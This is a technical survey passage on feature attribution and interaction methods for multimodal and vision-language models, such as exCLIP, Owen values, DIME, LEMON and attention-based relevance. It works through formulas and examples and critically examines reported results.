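exCLIP is the method of Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*. It needs access to the network's gradients, but no random masks. Let g(a) be the vector for image a and h(b) the vector for caption b. The similarity is the product g(a) · h(b), which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. With a black image r and an empty caption s as replacements, the second-order difference for the whole image and caption simplifies to:

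[g(a) − g(r)] · [h(b) − h(s)]

Each bracket depends on only one encoder. Moeller and colleagues move from the replacement to the real input in 50 small steps and average the gradients along the way. This divides the first bracket into one vector per patch and the second into one vector per word. The interaction between a patch and a word is the product of their vectors, so no pair needs its own model run. This shortcut requires separate encoders, so it doesn't work for a model with cross-attention between image and text.

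The entries sum to the second-order difference, which matches the similarity score only if the replacements have almost no similarity to anything. In the first row of the dog example, the entries would sum to 0.17, although the score is 0.30.

This also explains a disagreement between the papers. Moeller and colleagues argue that a dual encoder's predictions depend on interactions rather than on individual features, because the score is a product. Baniecki and colleagues think exCLIP did worse than FIxLIP in the deletion and insertion tests because exCLIP leaves out main effects and interactions within each modality. A caption can have a main effect in a dual encoder because the black image still produces a vector, which the caption can be more or less similar to. Moeller and colleagues' argument holds only if that similarity is negligible.

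Moeller and colleagues checked whether the image patch with the highest interaction with an object's name lay inside the human-drawn box around that object. On COCO photographs, it did in 79.0% of cases for OpenAI's CLIP, against 54.6% for the best alternative they tried. For images with two different objects, they also calculated the interaction between each object's name and the other object. It was negative in 65.6% of cases, so a mismatch often lowers CLIP's score for the caption instead of having no effect.

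The boxes show what people consider relevant, which may not be what the model uses. For another version of CLIP, an average of only 7% of the positive interaction for "snowboard" fell inside the box, compared with 92% for "sheep". The explanation may have failed, or the model may recognise snowboards by the snow. About half of the worst cases came from scenes such as bathrooms and offices, where certain objects usually appear together. This fits the second possibility.

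Moeller and colleagues calculate the interactions at the encoders' second-to-last layer to save compute. By then each position also contains information from others, so a high value at a patch doesn't prove that the evidence came from that part of the image. The method still has uses beyond debugging. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies it to CLIP to predict where people look.

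### Labelling pairs as synergistic or redundant

In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) build the distinction between synergy and redundancy into the model. Fixed encoders turn the inputs into sequences of patch and word vectors, which go to several small networks called experts. Each modality has an expert for its unique information, and there is one expert for synergy and another for redundancy. The prediction is a weighted mixture of the experts' outputs, and the training objective pushes each expert towards its role.

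To find synergistic pairs, Kim and colleagues average the second-order difference of the synergy expert's output. For redundant pairs they use the redundancy expert and a separate score. Let g(u), g(v) and g(u, v) be the increases in its output from adding feature u, feature v or both, and let g_max be the larger of g(u) and g(v). For a single coalition the score is:

R = max(0, min(g(u, v), g_max)) / (1 + |g(u, v) − g_max|)

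In the redundant case from the earlier table, all three increases are 2, so R = 2/(1 + 0) = 2. In the conflict case, g(u, v) is 0, so R = 0. R therefore distinguishes two cases that have the same second-order difference.

But R also labels some pairs as redundant when they are not. Suppose u adds 2 and v does nothing. Together they add 2, so R is again 2, although v couldn't replace u. The formula tests whether the better feature is enough on its own, but two features are redundant only if each is enough on its own. Using the smaller of g(u) and g(v) in the numerator would fix this case.

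Kim and colleagues tested the labels by masking pairs. They took the top 10% of features in each modality, formed all cross-modal pairs, and masked 5% of the pairs, either at random or in order of their scores. The tasks were to predict a film's genre from its poster and plot, an app screen's type from a screenshot and wireframe, and whether a tweet with an image is hate speech. The figures are F1 for films and accuracy for the others, in %:

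| Task | Pairs | No masking | Random pairs | Highest-scoring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Synergistic | 67.9 | 57.0 | 56.0 |
| Films | Redundant | 67.9 | 61.4 | 59.3 |
| App screens | Synergistic | 54.8 | 51.4 | 48.0 |
| App screens | Redundant | 54.8 | 52.4 | 51.7 |
| Tweets | Synergistic | 70.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| Tweets | Redundant | 70.0 | 68.4 | 67.5 |

Masking pairs chosen by score usually lowered performance more than masking pairs chosen at random, by up to 3.4 points, but most of the drop came simply from masking important features. The results come from one trained model per task. Masking synergistic pairs in tweets caused no extra drop, although Kim and colleagues describe the effect as consistent across all three datasets.

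The test also can't confirm the labels. Masking both features in a pair removes their separate effects along with their interaction, so it can hurt the prediction just because both features are important. If two features are redundant, masking either one alone should have little effect and masking both should have a large one, but Kim and colleagues only masked both together.

### Too many pairs to calculate or read

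The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. In a version of CLIP that splits each image into 196 patches, an image with a 30-token caption has 25,425 pairs, of which 5,880 link a patch to a token. exCLIP ran out of memory on this version when captions had more than 24 tokens. For such models, Baniecki and colleagues either keep only the cross-modal pairs or select the 72 features with the highest single-feature scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs. The second method can miss a feature whose positive and negative interactions cancel out.

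The table can have thousands of entries, too many to read, so most displays show only part of it. If the user chooses the word "dog", for example, the display shows that word's column as a heatmap of the patches that interact with it. This works well for a specific question, but the user has to know which word to choose. FIxLIP can also search for a small group of patches and words with a high combined score, though its greedy search may not find the best group.

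Medical captions add another difficulty because models split rare words into pieces. In an example from *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026), "saddle embolus", a large clot in the lung's main artery, becomes "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Their method uses a grammar parser to group such pieces into phrases, then masks each phrase as a whole. On captions of more than 30 words, this reduced the number of features from more than 70 to fewer than 15.

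The groups are easier to read, but the evidence that they are more faithful is mixed. In a combined deletion and insertion test, where higher is better, grouping scored 0.79 (standard deviation 0.41) on short captions and the raw pieces scored 0.73 (0.34). On long captions, the raw pieces did slightly better. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the raw version may follow the model's scattered attention to background noise and adverbs. A faithful explanation should include these if the model relies on them.

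Grouping can also hide errors. Treating "the right kidney" as one unit links the whole phrase to a region of the scan, but a user can no longer see whether the word "right" had any effect.

Searching only for the few interactions that matter also reduces the work. *ProxySPEX* (2025) fits decision trees to a language model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the important interactions from the trees. It needs a tenth as many model runs as an earlier method, SPEX, which handles about 1,000 features with tens of thousands of runs. The saving relies on a pattern found in language models, where interactions among many features usually come with interactions among smaller subsets of them. Image patches and words may not follow this pattern. In an XOR-like task, for example, a combination of features can affect the prediction even if none of its parts does so alone.

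## Ranking modalities and features in one explanation

Someone reading an explanation of a fused model usually wants to know both how much the X-ray mattered and which part of it mattered. One approach is to score every feature and add up the scores within each modality. If the scores keep their signs, this gives the same totals in the pneumonia example as treating each modality as a single player, because the only interaction there is between one word and one patch. When more features interact, the two calculations can give very different answers.

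### Why feature scores don't add up to the modality's score

Suppose a model answers a question about a photograph. Its output is 1 if it receives one key word and at least one of n patches that all show the same object. Otherwise the output is 0. To find the Shapley values, add the n + 1 features in a random order and note which one raises the output from 0 to 1. If the word comes first, the next patch gets the credit. If any patch comes before the word, the word gets the credit. Each feature is equally likely to come first, so the word does so with probability 1/(n + 1), and:

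Image total = 1/(n + 1)

Now suppose the model needs the word and all n patches, because each patch shows a different part of the object. The output rises only when the last feature arrives. The word is last with probability 1/(n + 1), and a patch is last the rest of the time:

Image total = n/(n + 1)

With 49 patches, the image gets 2% of the output in the first case and 98% in the second. Yet in both cases the output is 0 with only the image or only the word, and 1 with both. If each modality is one player, each gets 1/2.

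The feature totals also depend on how finely the researchers divide the image. Cutting the same object into more patches lowers the image's total in the first case and raises it in the second, even though the photograph and the model stay the same. MM-SHAP's shares have this problem because they are sums over features, and taking absolute values doesn't help when all the scores are positive.

Shapley values split an interaction equally among the players in it. An interaction between one word and one image patch goes half to the text and half to the image, whether the players are features or modalities. If one word interacts with two patches at once, the image gets two thirds of the interaction when the players are features but half when they are modalities.

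### Treating each group as one player

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the Shapley formula directly to groups of features, treating each group as either wholly present or wholly absent. SHAPE and HAIM do the same with modalities as the groups, but they use performance as the value function v, whereas *groupShapley* explains single predictions. Grouping also saves a lot of computation, since putting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than 10^13.

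Jullum and colleagues prove that the scores of a group's features add up to the group's score if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Independence matters because they define v(S) as the expected output given the features in S, so a known feature also provides information about the hidden ones related to it. Fused models rarely meet both conditions. Even a late-fusion model that adds an image score to a text score usually fails the independence condition, because an X-ray and a note about the same patient are related.

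Jullum and colleagues also simulated models with ten features to measure the gap. It grew as the features in different groups became more correlated. Adding products of two features from different groups to a linear model made no difference, as the equal split predicts. In a nonlinear model, they found a large gap even with independent features. But each interaction in that model also involved only two features, so the true gap should be zero. The gap they found probably came from the random sampling they used to estimate v.

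Group scores are easy to read but can omit important details. Jullum and colleagues grouped the features in a car insurance example into personal information, track record and car. For a single mother of four, personal information raised the predicted chance of a claim the most. They suggest this is because she drives 27 miles to work and two of her children drive. That is plausible, but the group contains 13 features, and its score can't show which of them mattered.

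### The Owen value

The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, scores features while keeping the group totals intact. It is like the Shapley value, except that the features of a group always arrive one after another. First put the groups in a random order, then put the features within each group in a random order, and average what each feature adds. Sussek and Heindorf (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, give the formula for a feature i as:

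Ωᵢ = Σ Σ w(H) × w(S) × ( v(H ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(H ∪ S) )

H is any set of other groups, each included in full, and S is any set of other features from i's own group. The weights w(H) and w(S) are the usual Shapley weights for the order of the groups and the order of features within i's group, respectively.

Because a group's features are added consecutively, their contributions in any order sum to the contribution of the whole group. The Owen values of a group's features therefore sum to the group's Shapley value.

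When the photograph has two patches (n = 2), the image comes before the word in half of the orders, and the patches add nothing. In the other half, the word comes first. If one patch is enough, whichever patch comes first then adds 1. Each patch does so in half of these orders, so its Owen value is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the model needs both patches, whichever comes second adds 1, and each patch again gets 1/4.

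| Method | One patch is enough | Both patches are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of features | Word 2/3, each patch 1/6 | Word 1/3, each patch 1/3 |
| Shapley values of modalities | Text 1/2, image 1/2 | Text 1/2, image 1/2 |
| Owen values | Word 1/2, each patch 1/4 | Word 1/2, each patch 1/4 |

The Owen values agree with the modality scores in both cases, but they are the same in both, so a reader can't tell from them whether the second patch is redundant or necessary. Finding out requires interaction scores or further tests in which one patch is missing.

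Sussek and Heindorf use Owen values to explain models that predict new events in a network, such as a user editing a Wikipedia page. Each past event is a group whose players include the event's features and time. The scores within events exposed an error in how a widely used program extracted timestamps, whereas a single score per event would not have shown which part of the event was wrong.

Owen values take less computation than Shapley values of features, but they still take a lot. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) estimates that one exact Owen value requires evaluating about 2^(g + m) coalitions, where g is the number of groups and m is the number of features in the group. With two modalities g is small, but an image with 49 patches still makes exact calculation infeasible. That paper therefore samples coalitions at random,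 as do Sussek and Heindorf.

Groups can also be nested, so that an image divides into regions and each region into smaller ones. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classifiers. The method keeps splitting the highest-scoring regions until it has used a fixed number of model runs, so it uses few of them on the background.

Researchers can also score the features first and then rescale those scores to agree with the modality scores. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores image patches and words from signals inside the model, then multiplies all the image scores by one factor so that the image and text totals match the Shapley shares of the two modalities.

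### What fixed groups leave out

The Owen value tests a feature only when every other group is either complete or absent. Rashid and colleagues give an example with six features in groups of two, three and one. The Owen value of a feature in the first group depends on eight comparisons, while its ordinary Shapley value uses all 32. For a fused model, the Owen value therefore scores a patch only with the whole note or with none of it.

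The Owen value can hide a modality's role. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia if it finds at least two of three signs: the word "cough" in the note, the word "fever" in the note, and an opacity on the X-ray. One patient has all three. The signs are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. But the opacity's Owen value is zero, because the opacity isn't enough for a prediction without the note and isn't needed with the whole note. Each word gets 1/2. The zero correctly describes the effect of removing the whole X-ray or the whole note, but it would mislead a doctor who suspects that the fever was a recording error, because without the fever the prediction depends on the X-ray.

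The choice of groups also changes the scores, even when the model and its outputs stay the same. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if its input includes an X-ray, a note and lab values. If each is its own group, each gets 1/3. If the researchers combine the note and lab values into one group, "clinical data", the X-ray gets 1/2 and the note and lab values get 1/4 each.

Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping features and suggest trying several groupings. Features can be grouped by data type or by statistical dependence. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) argues for grouping by dependence because strongly related features tend to change together. Grouping by modality uses data type instead, so if a doctor copies a lab value into a note, the same information ends up in two groups.

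An image has no obvious set of groups. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue that the usefulness of Owen values depends critically on how the groups are chosen, and that a plain grid can split one object or merge unrelated ones. Rashid and colleagues build their regions by merging neighbouring areas with similar colours. When they ignored colour, a measure of overlap between the explanations and the labelled objects fell by 12.6%. Some of that drop is expected, since regions that follow colour also tend to follow the outlines of objects.

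### LIME and DIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model, called a surrogate, to the complex one near a single input. LIME divides the input into pieces, such as words or image regions, hides random sets of them, and records the complex model's output each time. It then fits a weighted sum of the visible pieces to these outputs, giving more importance to samples closer to the original input. Each piece's coefficient is its score, and a positive score means that the piece supports the prediction.

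LIME's result depends on which altered inputs count as close to the original, a choice that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* identifies as LIME's defining assumption. KernelSHAP also fits a weighted sum to masked inputs, but it weights those inputs so that the coefficients are Shapley values, which LIME's are not guaranteed to be. LIME's surrogate also has no interaction terms, so the joint effect of a word and an image patch gets mixed into their separate scores.

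*DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) separates the effects that the image and text each have on their own from their interaction before applying LIME. It uses the same averages as EMAP, but to explain one prediction rather than to measure accuracy on a dataset. The EMAP score contains the separate effects, and the rest of the model's output is the interaction. DIME then runs LIME on each part, altering one modality at a time. This gives four lists of scores, two for the separate effects of the image and text and two for their roles in the interaction.

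In one example, LXMERT is asked "What is the table made of?" about a photograph of a glass table holding a bottle and a wine glass, and it answers "glass". The separate effects of the image highlight all the glass objects, because each makes that answer more likely whatever the question is. The interaction highlights only the table, which suggests that the model connected the question with the right object. Ordinary LIME highlights parts of the table and the bottle, so a reader couldn't rule out that the bottle had prompted the answer.

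DIME's averages require many model runs. Computing them for one input takes N² runs with N sample pairs, and LIME needs them again for every mask. Lyu and colleagues reduce this to N runs per mask by storing the N² results and updating only the part that changes. With 100 sample pairs and 800 masks, that is still 80,000 runs for each modality, after an initial 10,000 that all the explanations share. A third modality would raise the initial number of runs to N³ and create three kinds of pairwise interaction and one three-way interaction.

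Lyu and colleagues tested DIME on artificial data with a known rule. Each input was two lists of ten numbers, and the label depended on the sum of all the numbers plus the sum of the products of matching entries. A network learned this rule with 97.3% accuracy. DIME's scores for the separate effects of the first list had a correlation of 0.98 with the true scores, and its interaction scores had one of 0.96.

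For plain LIME the correlations were 0.70 and 0.63, which Lyu and colleagues unfairly take as evidence that LIME is inaccurate. LIME estimates the total effect of each entry, which is its separate effect plus its interaction. In this dataset the two parts are uncorrelated and vary equally, so even a perfect estimate of the total would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with each part. The test does show that DIME can separate the two parts.

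In another test, Lyu and colleagues changed the question about a photograph. The scores for the image's separate effects hardly changed, while its interaction scores changed a lot. The separate effects are averaged over many questions, so they should hardly depend on any one of them. The result therefore confirms that the program works as designed, but it doesn't show that the model has separate and interacting parts.

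The errors that DIME revealed are more useful. In 8 of 118 cases, LXMERT had connected the question with the wrong object, which happened to have the right property, so checking the model's answers would not expose the mistake. When asked about a dog's paws, for example, LXMERT relied on a white cat nearby.

### LEMON: one surrogate for both levels

DIME produces four lists rather than one ranking. *LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) fits a single surrogate model to all the modalities and uses its coefficients to score both the modalities and the features within them. The method has four steps.

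LEMON divides every modality into pieces, such as image regions, words and table entries. A mask z covers the pieces of all modalities, with a 1 for each visible piece and a 0 for each hidden one. For each mask, LEMON runs the model and records an output y, such as the logit of a diagnosis. The question-answering experiments used 800 random masks per explanation.

**Weights.** Masks that hide less of the input should count more. If LEMON simply counted hidden pieces, hiding an entire five-word question would hardly matter next to an image with 100 regions. It therefore measures the distance separately for each modality, as the fraction of its pieces that are hidden:

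d_m(z) = hidden pieces in modality m / all pieces in modality m

It divides each d_m by its interquartile range over the sampled masks, so that the distances of all modalities vary by a similar amount. The overall distance D(z) is the average of these scaled values, and the weight of the mask is:

π(z) = exp( −D(z)² / σ² )

Here σ is the median distance, so a mask at that distance gets a weight of about 0.37.

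**Fitting.** The surrogate is β₀ + z·β, with one coefficient in β for each piece. LEMON chooses the coefficients that minimise:

(1/2N) Σ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − zᵢ·β)² + λ(1 − ρ) Σ τ_m ‖β_m‖₂ + λρ ‖β‖₁

The first term is the weighted squared error over the N masks. The other two are penalties that together form a sparse group lasso. ‖β_m‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients in modality m, and penalising it can push all of that modality's coefficients to zero. ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients, and penalising it pushes the coefficients of single pieces to zero. λ sets the overall strength of the penalties, ρ sets the balance between them, and τ_m corrects for modalities that have more pieces or whose pieces vary less. Qin and colleagues set ρ to 0.9 for question answering, which put most of the weight on the penalty for single pieces.

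The score of a piece is the absolute value of its coefficient, and the coefficient's sign shows whether the piece raises or lowers the output. The score of a modality m is ‖β_m‖₂, the L2 norm of its vector of coefficients.

In the pneumonia example, with equally likely masks, equal weights and no penalties, the coefficients are 3 for "cough", 2 for the lung patch and −0.5 for each of the other two features. The text's score is √(3² + 0.5²) = 3.04, and the image's is √(2² + 0.5²) = 2.06.

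A modality's score need not equal the effect of the modality as a whole, even though both levels come from one fit. Under the same conditions, a linear fit to the photograph example with two patches gives each patch a coefficient of 1/4, whether one patch is enough or both are necessary. The word's coefficient is 3/4 if one patch is enough and 1/4 if both are necessary. The image's share of the total is therefore 40% in the first case and 67% in the second, compared with 50% in both cases when the modalities are the players.

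Taking the square root of the summed squares can also lower a modality's score just because its evidence is spread over more pieces. For example, if researchers split an image region with a coefficient of 2 into four equal parts with coefficients of 0.5, the coefficients still sum to 2, but √(4 × 0.5²) is only 1.

### How LEMON compares with DIME and MM-SHAP

Qin and colleagues compared the three methods on questions from VQAv2. The deletion score in the table measures how far the output falls as features are removed from most to least important, so higher is better. Stability is the rank correlation between the scores from repeated runs, where 1 means the same order every time.

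| Model | Method | Deletion score | Stability | Model calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | DIME | 1.28 | 0.92 | 180,857 | 61.3 |
| CLIP | MM-SHAP | 0.76 | 0.72 | 96,030 | 9.8 |
| CLIP | LEMON | 1.10 | 0.68 | 2,714 | 7.5 |
| LXMERT | DIME | 1.41 | 0.55 | 263,610 | 42.6 |
| LXMERT | MM-SHAP | 0.99 | 0.69 | 103,622 | 30.7 |
| LXMERT | LEMON | 1.37 | 0.60 | 5,126 | 20.6 |

DIME has the best deletion scores by a small margin, but it takes two to eight times as long as LEMON. The difference between the two methods' scores is small compared with the variation between questions. On CLIP, the standard deviation is about 2.8 for both. MM-SHAP takes only 1.3 times as long as LEMON on CLIP and 1.5 times as long on LXMERT.

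The numbers of model calls are hard to interpret. LEMON uses 800 masks, so it should need about 800 calls per explanation, but the table reports 2,714. For every method in the table, the standard deviation of the calls is about 57% of the mean, as it would be for a running total over the questions. If so, LEMON still made far fewer calls than the others, but the figures don't show how many calls one explanation takes. The times are a more reliable way to compare the methods.

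LEMON's main weakness is stability. It was the least stable method on CLIP and the second most stable of the three on LXMERT. Qin and colleagues attribute the instability to the random masks and to the way sparse fitting chooses among related pieces, and they suggest combining several runs. In the time DIME takes to run once, LEMON can run eight times on CLIP but only twice on LXMERT.

### Explaining a chest X-ray classifier

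Qin and colleagues also applied LEMON to a version of the CaMCheX classifier that received a frontal chest X-ray, the clinical reason for the scan, and vital signs such as temperature and heart rate. They compared the image regions LEMON highlighted with ellipses that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities. The comparison covered 24 cases, each pairing one patient's study with one finding. In every case, the model had given the finding a probability of at least 0.7 and a radiologist had marked it with high certainty, so the comparison did not test how LEMON explains the model's mistakes.

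| Finding | Cases | Image | Text | Vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Enlarged heart | 11 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Partly collapsed lung | 5 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Fluid around the lung | 5 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Each of these shares is a sum of absolute coefficients divided by the total, whereas LEMON ranks modalities by group norms. The other three cases were of oedema (fluid in the lungs). Qin and colleagues don't average these separately, but judging by the other rows, the image's share was only about a quarter and the text's about two thirds. In the one oedema case they show, the word "edema" in the text had a coefficient of 29.66, while the next word had 0.18. The overall share of 0.68 therefore combines predictions based mainly on the X-ray with at least one where the text named the finding.

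The image scores agreed fairly well with the radiologists. In the median case, the eight highest-scoring regions covered 97.2% of the marked area. But on average, giving more weight to higher-scoring regions, only 41.2% of a region's area lay inside the marks. Large regions cover an abnormality more easily, so a comparison with chance is more informative. Qin and colleagues moved the ellipses to random positions and measured how much brighter the heatmap was inside the real ellipses than inside the moved ones. The median result was 2.3 standard deviations above the random average, but only 1.2 for partly collapsed lungs.

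Agreement with radiologists does not prove that the model used those regions, and the study had no comparable check on the modality shares. One such check would be to swap the clinical text between patients and see whether the predictions change most in the cases where LEMON assigns the text a large share.

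## Tracing contributions inside the network

The main advantage of white-box methods is speed. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every pixel and word in a single pass. This takes as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the model, whereas DIME needed tens of thousands of runs. White-box methods can also show at which layer one modality starts to affect another. But they require the model's weights and activations, so outsiders can't apply them to a model like GPT-5 that they can only query.

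### Three ways to use gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. The simplest score, input-times-gradient, multiplies that rate by the feature's value. It assumes that the output changes in a straight line between zero and the current value, and that zero means the feature is absent. Zero is black for a pixel, but in a standardised table of patient data it means that the feature has its average value, not that it is absent.

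Integrated gradients, like exCLIP, averages the gradient along a path from a chosen replacement input to the real one. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the total change in that feature. The scores sum to the change in output, but the path includes inputs that don't occur in practice, such as half-darkened X-rays and vectors halfway between a word and a blank.

The pneumonia example shows how input-times-gradient and integrated gradients relate to the earlier scores. Let x and t go from 0 (replaced) to 1 (present) for the image and text, and suppose the log-odds are x + 2t + xt, which matches all four runs. Input-times-gradient then gives 2 for the image and 3 for the text, the same as the removal scores. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and 2.5, the same as the Shapley values. A real network can depart from this formula between those four inputs. For example, if its output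 levels off before x reaches 1, the gradient with respect to x is zero at x = 1, and so is the image's input-times-gradient score.

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late layer, which are grids of activations that roughly follow the layout of the image. It weights each map by its average gradient, adds up the maps and sets negative totals to zero, so evidence against the prediction disappears from the heatmap. The method assumes that each grid position still corresponds to the same part of the image, and a table has no such grid.

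### Do attention weights explain predictions?

Attention weights are even easier to obtain than gradients, because the model computes them anyway. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that these weights mostly fail as explanations. They trained recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, and compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. The average rank correlation with the gradients (1 would be perfect agreement) ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks.

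Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". They found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the model's output stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. A reader shown the second set of weights would have inferred a different reason for the same prediction.

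Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the second argument, because Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some tasks hardly need attention. With equal weights on all words, the F1 score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so other weights would be expected to work too. For detecting diabetes in hospital notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In this task, Jain and Wallace had also found that shuffling the weights often changed positive predictions a lot.

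Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a simpler network that looks at each word in isolation, and gave it fixed attention weights from different sources. The "adversarial" weights came from a model trained to make similar predictions with different attention. The figures are F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
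| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly contain information about which words matter for the task, and the adversarial weights are much worse except on anaemia. But weights can help a second model without explaining the first. By the time a recurrent network computes its attention, the vector at each word also contains information from the surrounding words.

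Both papers relied mainly on experiments, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out, and those experiments used text alone. Later work on images and text supports a middle position. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) masked the 30% of image patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma, so the models were using information from those patches. Masking a random 30% would also lower accuracy somewhat, so the drop alone doesn't show how well attention ranks the patches. Whether attention was concentrated or scattered had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right (−0.012 over 3,090 cases), so a sharp heatmap is not a reason to trust an answer.

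Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show that a feature lowered the model's confidence in a prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the feature with the largest score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the score implied. With raw attention, confidence often rose, which means the feature had been lowering it. Raw attention was among the worst of the nine methods they tested, and methods that multiply attention by its gradient did much better.

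Researchers can also test a connection by cutting it. *From Vision to Language* (2026) uses attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen groups of tokens, to study how models distinguish correct captions from altered ones. This measures the connection's effect directly, but testing each connection or group of connections requires another run of the model.

### Following relevance through the layers

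Raw attention also covers only one layer at a time. In a transformer, every layer mixes information between tokens, so by the last layer an image patch's vector may contain a good deal of text. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, keep track of this mixing. Each layer has several sets of attention weights, called heads. Their method multiplies each weight in A by its gradient ∇A, sets negative results to zero and averages over the heads:

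Ā = average over heads of (∇A × A)⁺

If text and image form one sequence, the layers use only self-attention, in which tokens draw on others in the same sequence. A matrix R records how relevant each input token is to each current token. It starts as the identity matrix, with every token relevant only to itself, and each layer updates it:

R ← R + Ā·R

Suppose the input is one word and one patch, and the model bases its prediction on the word's final vector. In Ā for layer 1, the word receives 0.1 from itself and 0.3 from the patch, and the patch receives 0.2 from the word and 0.1 from itself. In Ā for layer 2, the word receives 0.1 from itself and 0.5 from the patch.

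| Current token | Relevance of the original word | Relevance of the original patch |
|---|---|---|
| Word after layer 1 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Patch after layer 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Word after layer 2 | 1.31 | 0.88 |

The patch's final score is 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.88, and the word's is 1.1 + 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.31. The last term in the word's score, 0.5 × 0.2, is the text's contribution through the patch. Using layer 2 alone, the patch's score would have been five times the word's.

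Models such as LXMERT also have cross-attention, in which one modality's tokens draw on the other's. The method then keeps four matrices. R_tt and R_ii cover relevance within the text and within the image and start as identity matrices. R_ti covers the relevance of image tokens to text tokens, R_it covers the reverse, and both start at zero. When the text draws on the image, the updates are:

R_ti ← R_ti + R̄_ttᵀ · Ā · R̄_ii

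R_tt ← R_tt + Ā · R_it

The method computes R̄ by subtracting the identity matrix from R, scaling each row to sum to 1, and adding the identity matrix back. In later self-attention layers within the text, R_tt and R_ti each grow by Ā times their current value. The final scores come from the row for the token that the classifier uses, usually a summary token added to the start of the text.

Chefer and colleagues tested the scores on 10,000 questions about photographs by removing tokens in order of relevance. When they removed LXMERT's image tokens from least to most relevant, accuracy held up well even after more than 80% were gone. When they removed text tokens instead, an older, more complicated method did about as well.

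They ran these tests on each modality separately, so the results support ranking patches against patches and words against words, but not patches against words. In the earlier example of one word and one patch, now with cross-attention, suppose earlier layers have raised R_tt to 1.2 and R_ii to 1.1, and Ā is 0.4. The scaling turns both R values into 2, so the patch scores 2 × 0.4 × 2 = 1.6. Without the scaling, it would score 1.2 × 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.53. The word scores 1.2 either way, so which modality looks more important depends on the scaling rule. Rescaling the totals to Shapley shares, as *Tracing the Evidence* does, avoids this problem.

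The method also leaves out the transformer's MLPs, small networks that process each token separately between attention steps. Mann and colleagues found that MLPs accounted for 48% to 82% of the growth in the correct answer's lead at the layer where they measured it. MLPs don't move information between tokens, and the gradients in Ā partly reflect their effect, but R has no term for how they change a token's content.

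### Splitting each layer by sensor

*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park et al., 2025) studies models that map the vehicles around a car by combining cameras with radar or LiDAR, which measures distance with lasers. Its method, LMD, splits every activation in the network, not just the attention, into a camera part, a radar part and a "bias" part for the network's constants.

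In a linear layer this is simple, because the output for a sum of parts is the sum of their outputs. Nonlinear layers take two passes. The first runs the model normally and records the ratio of output to input for each neuron. The second multiplies each part by that fixed ratio. For ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the ratio is 1 if the neuron was active and 0 if not:

| Camera part | Radar part | Bias part | Total | ReLU output | Ratio | Parts after ReLU |
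|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 3, −1, 0.5 |
| 1 | −3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Normalisation layers rescale activations and add constants. LMD applies the scale to every part and assigns the constants to the bias part. One type, LayerNorm, calculates its scale from the current input, so LMD stores the scale from the first pass and treats it as fixed. The parts then sum exactly to the original output at every layer.

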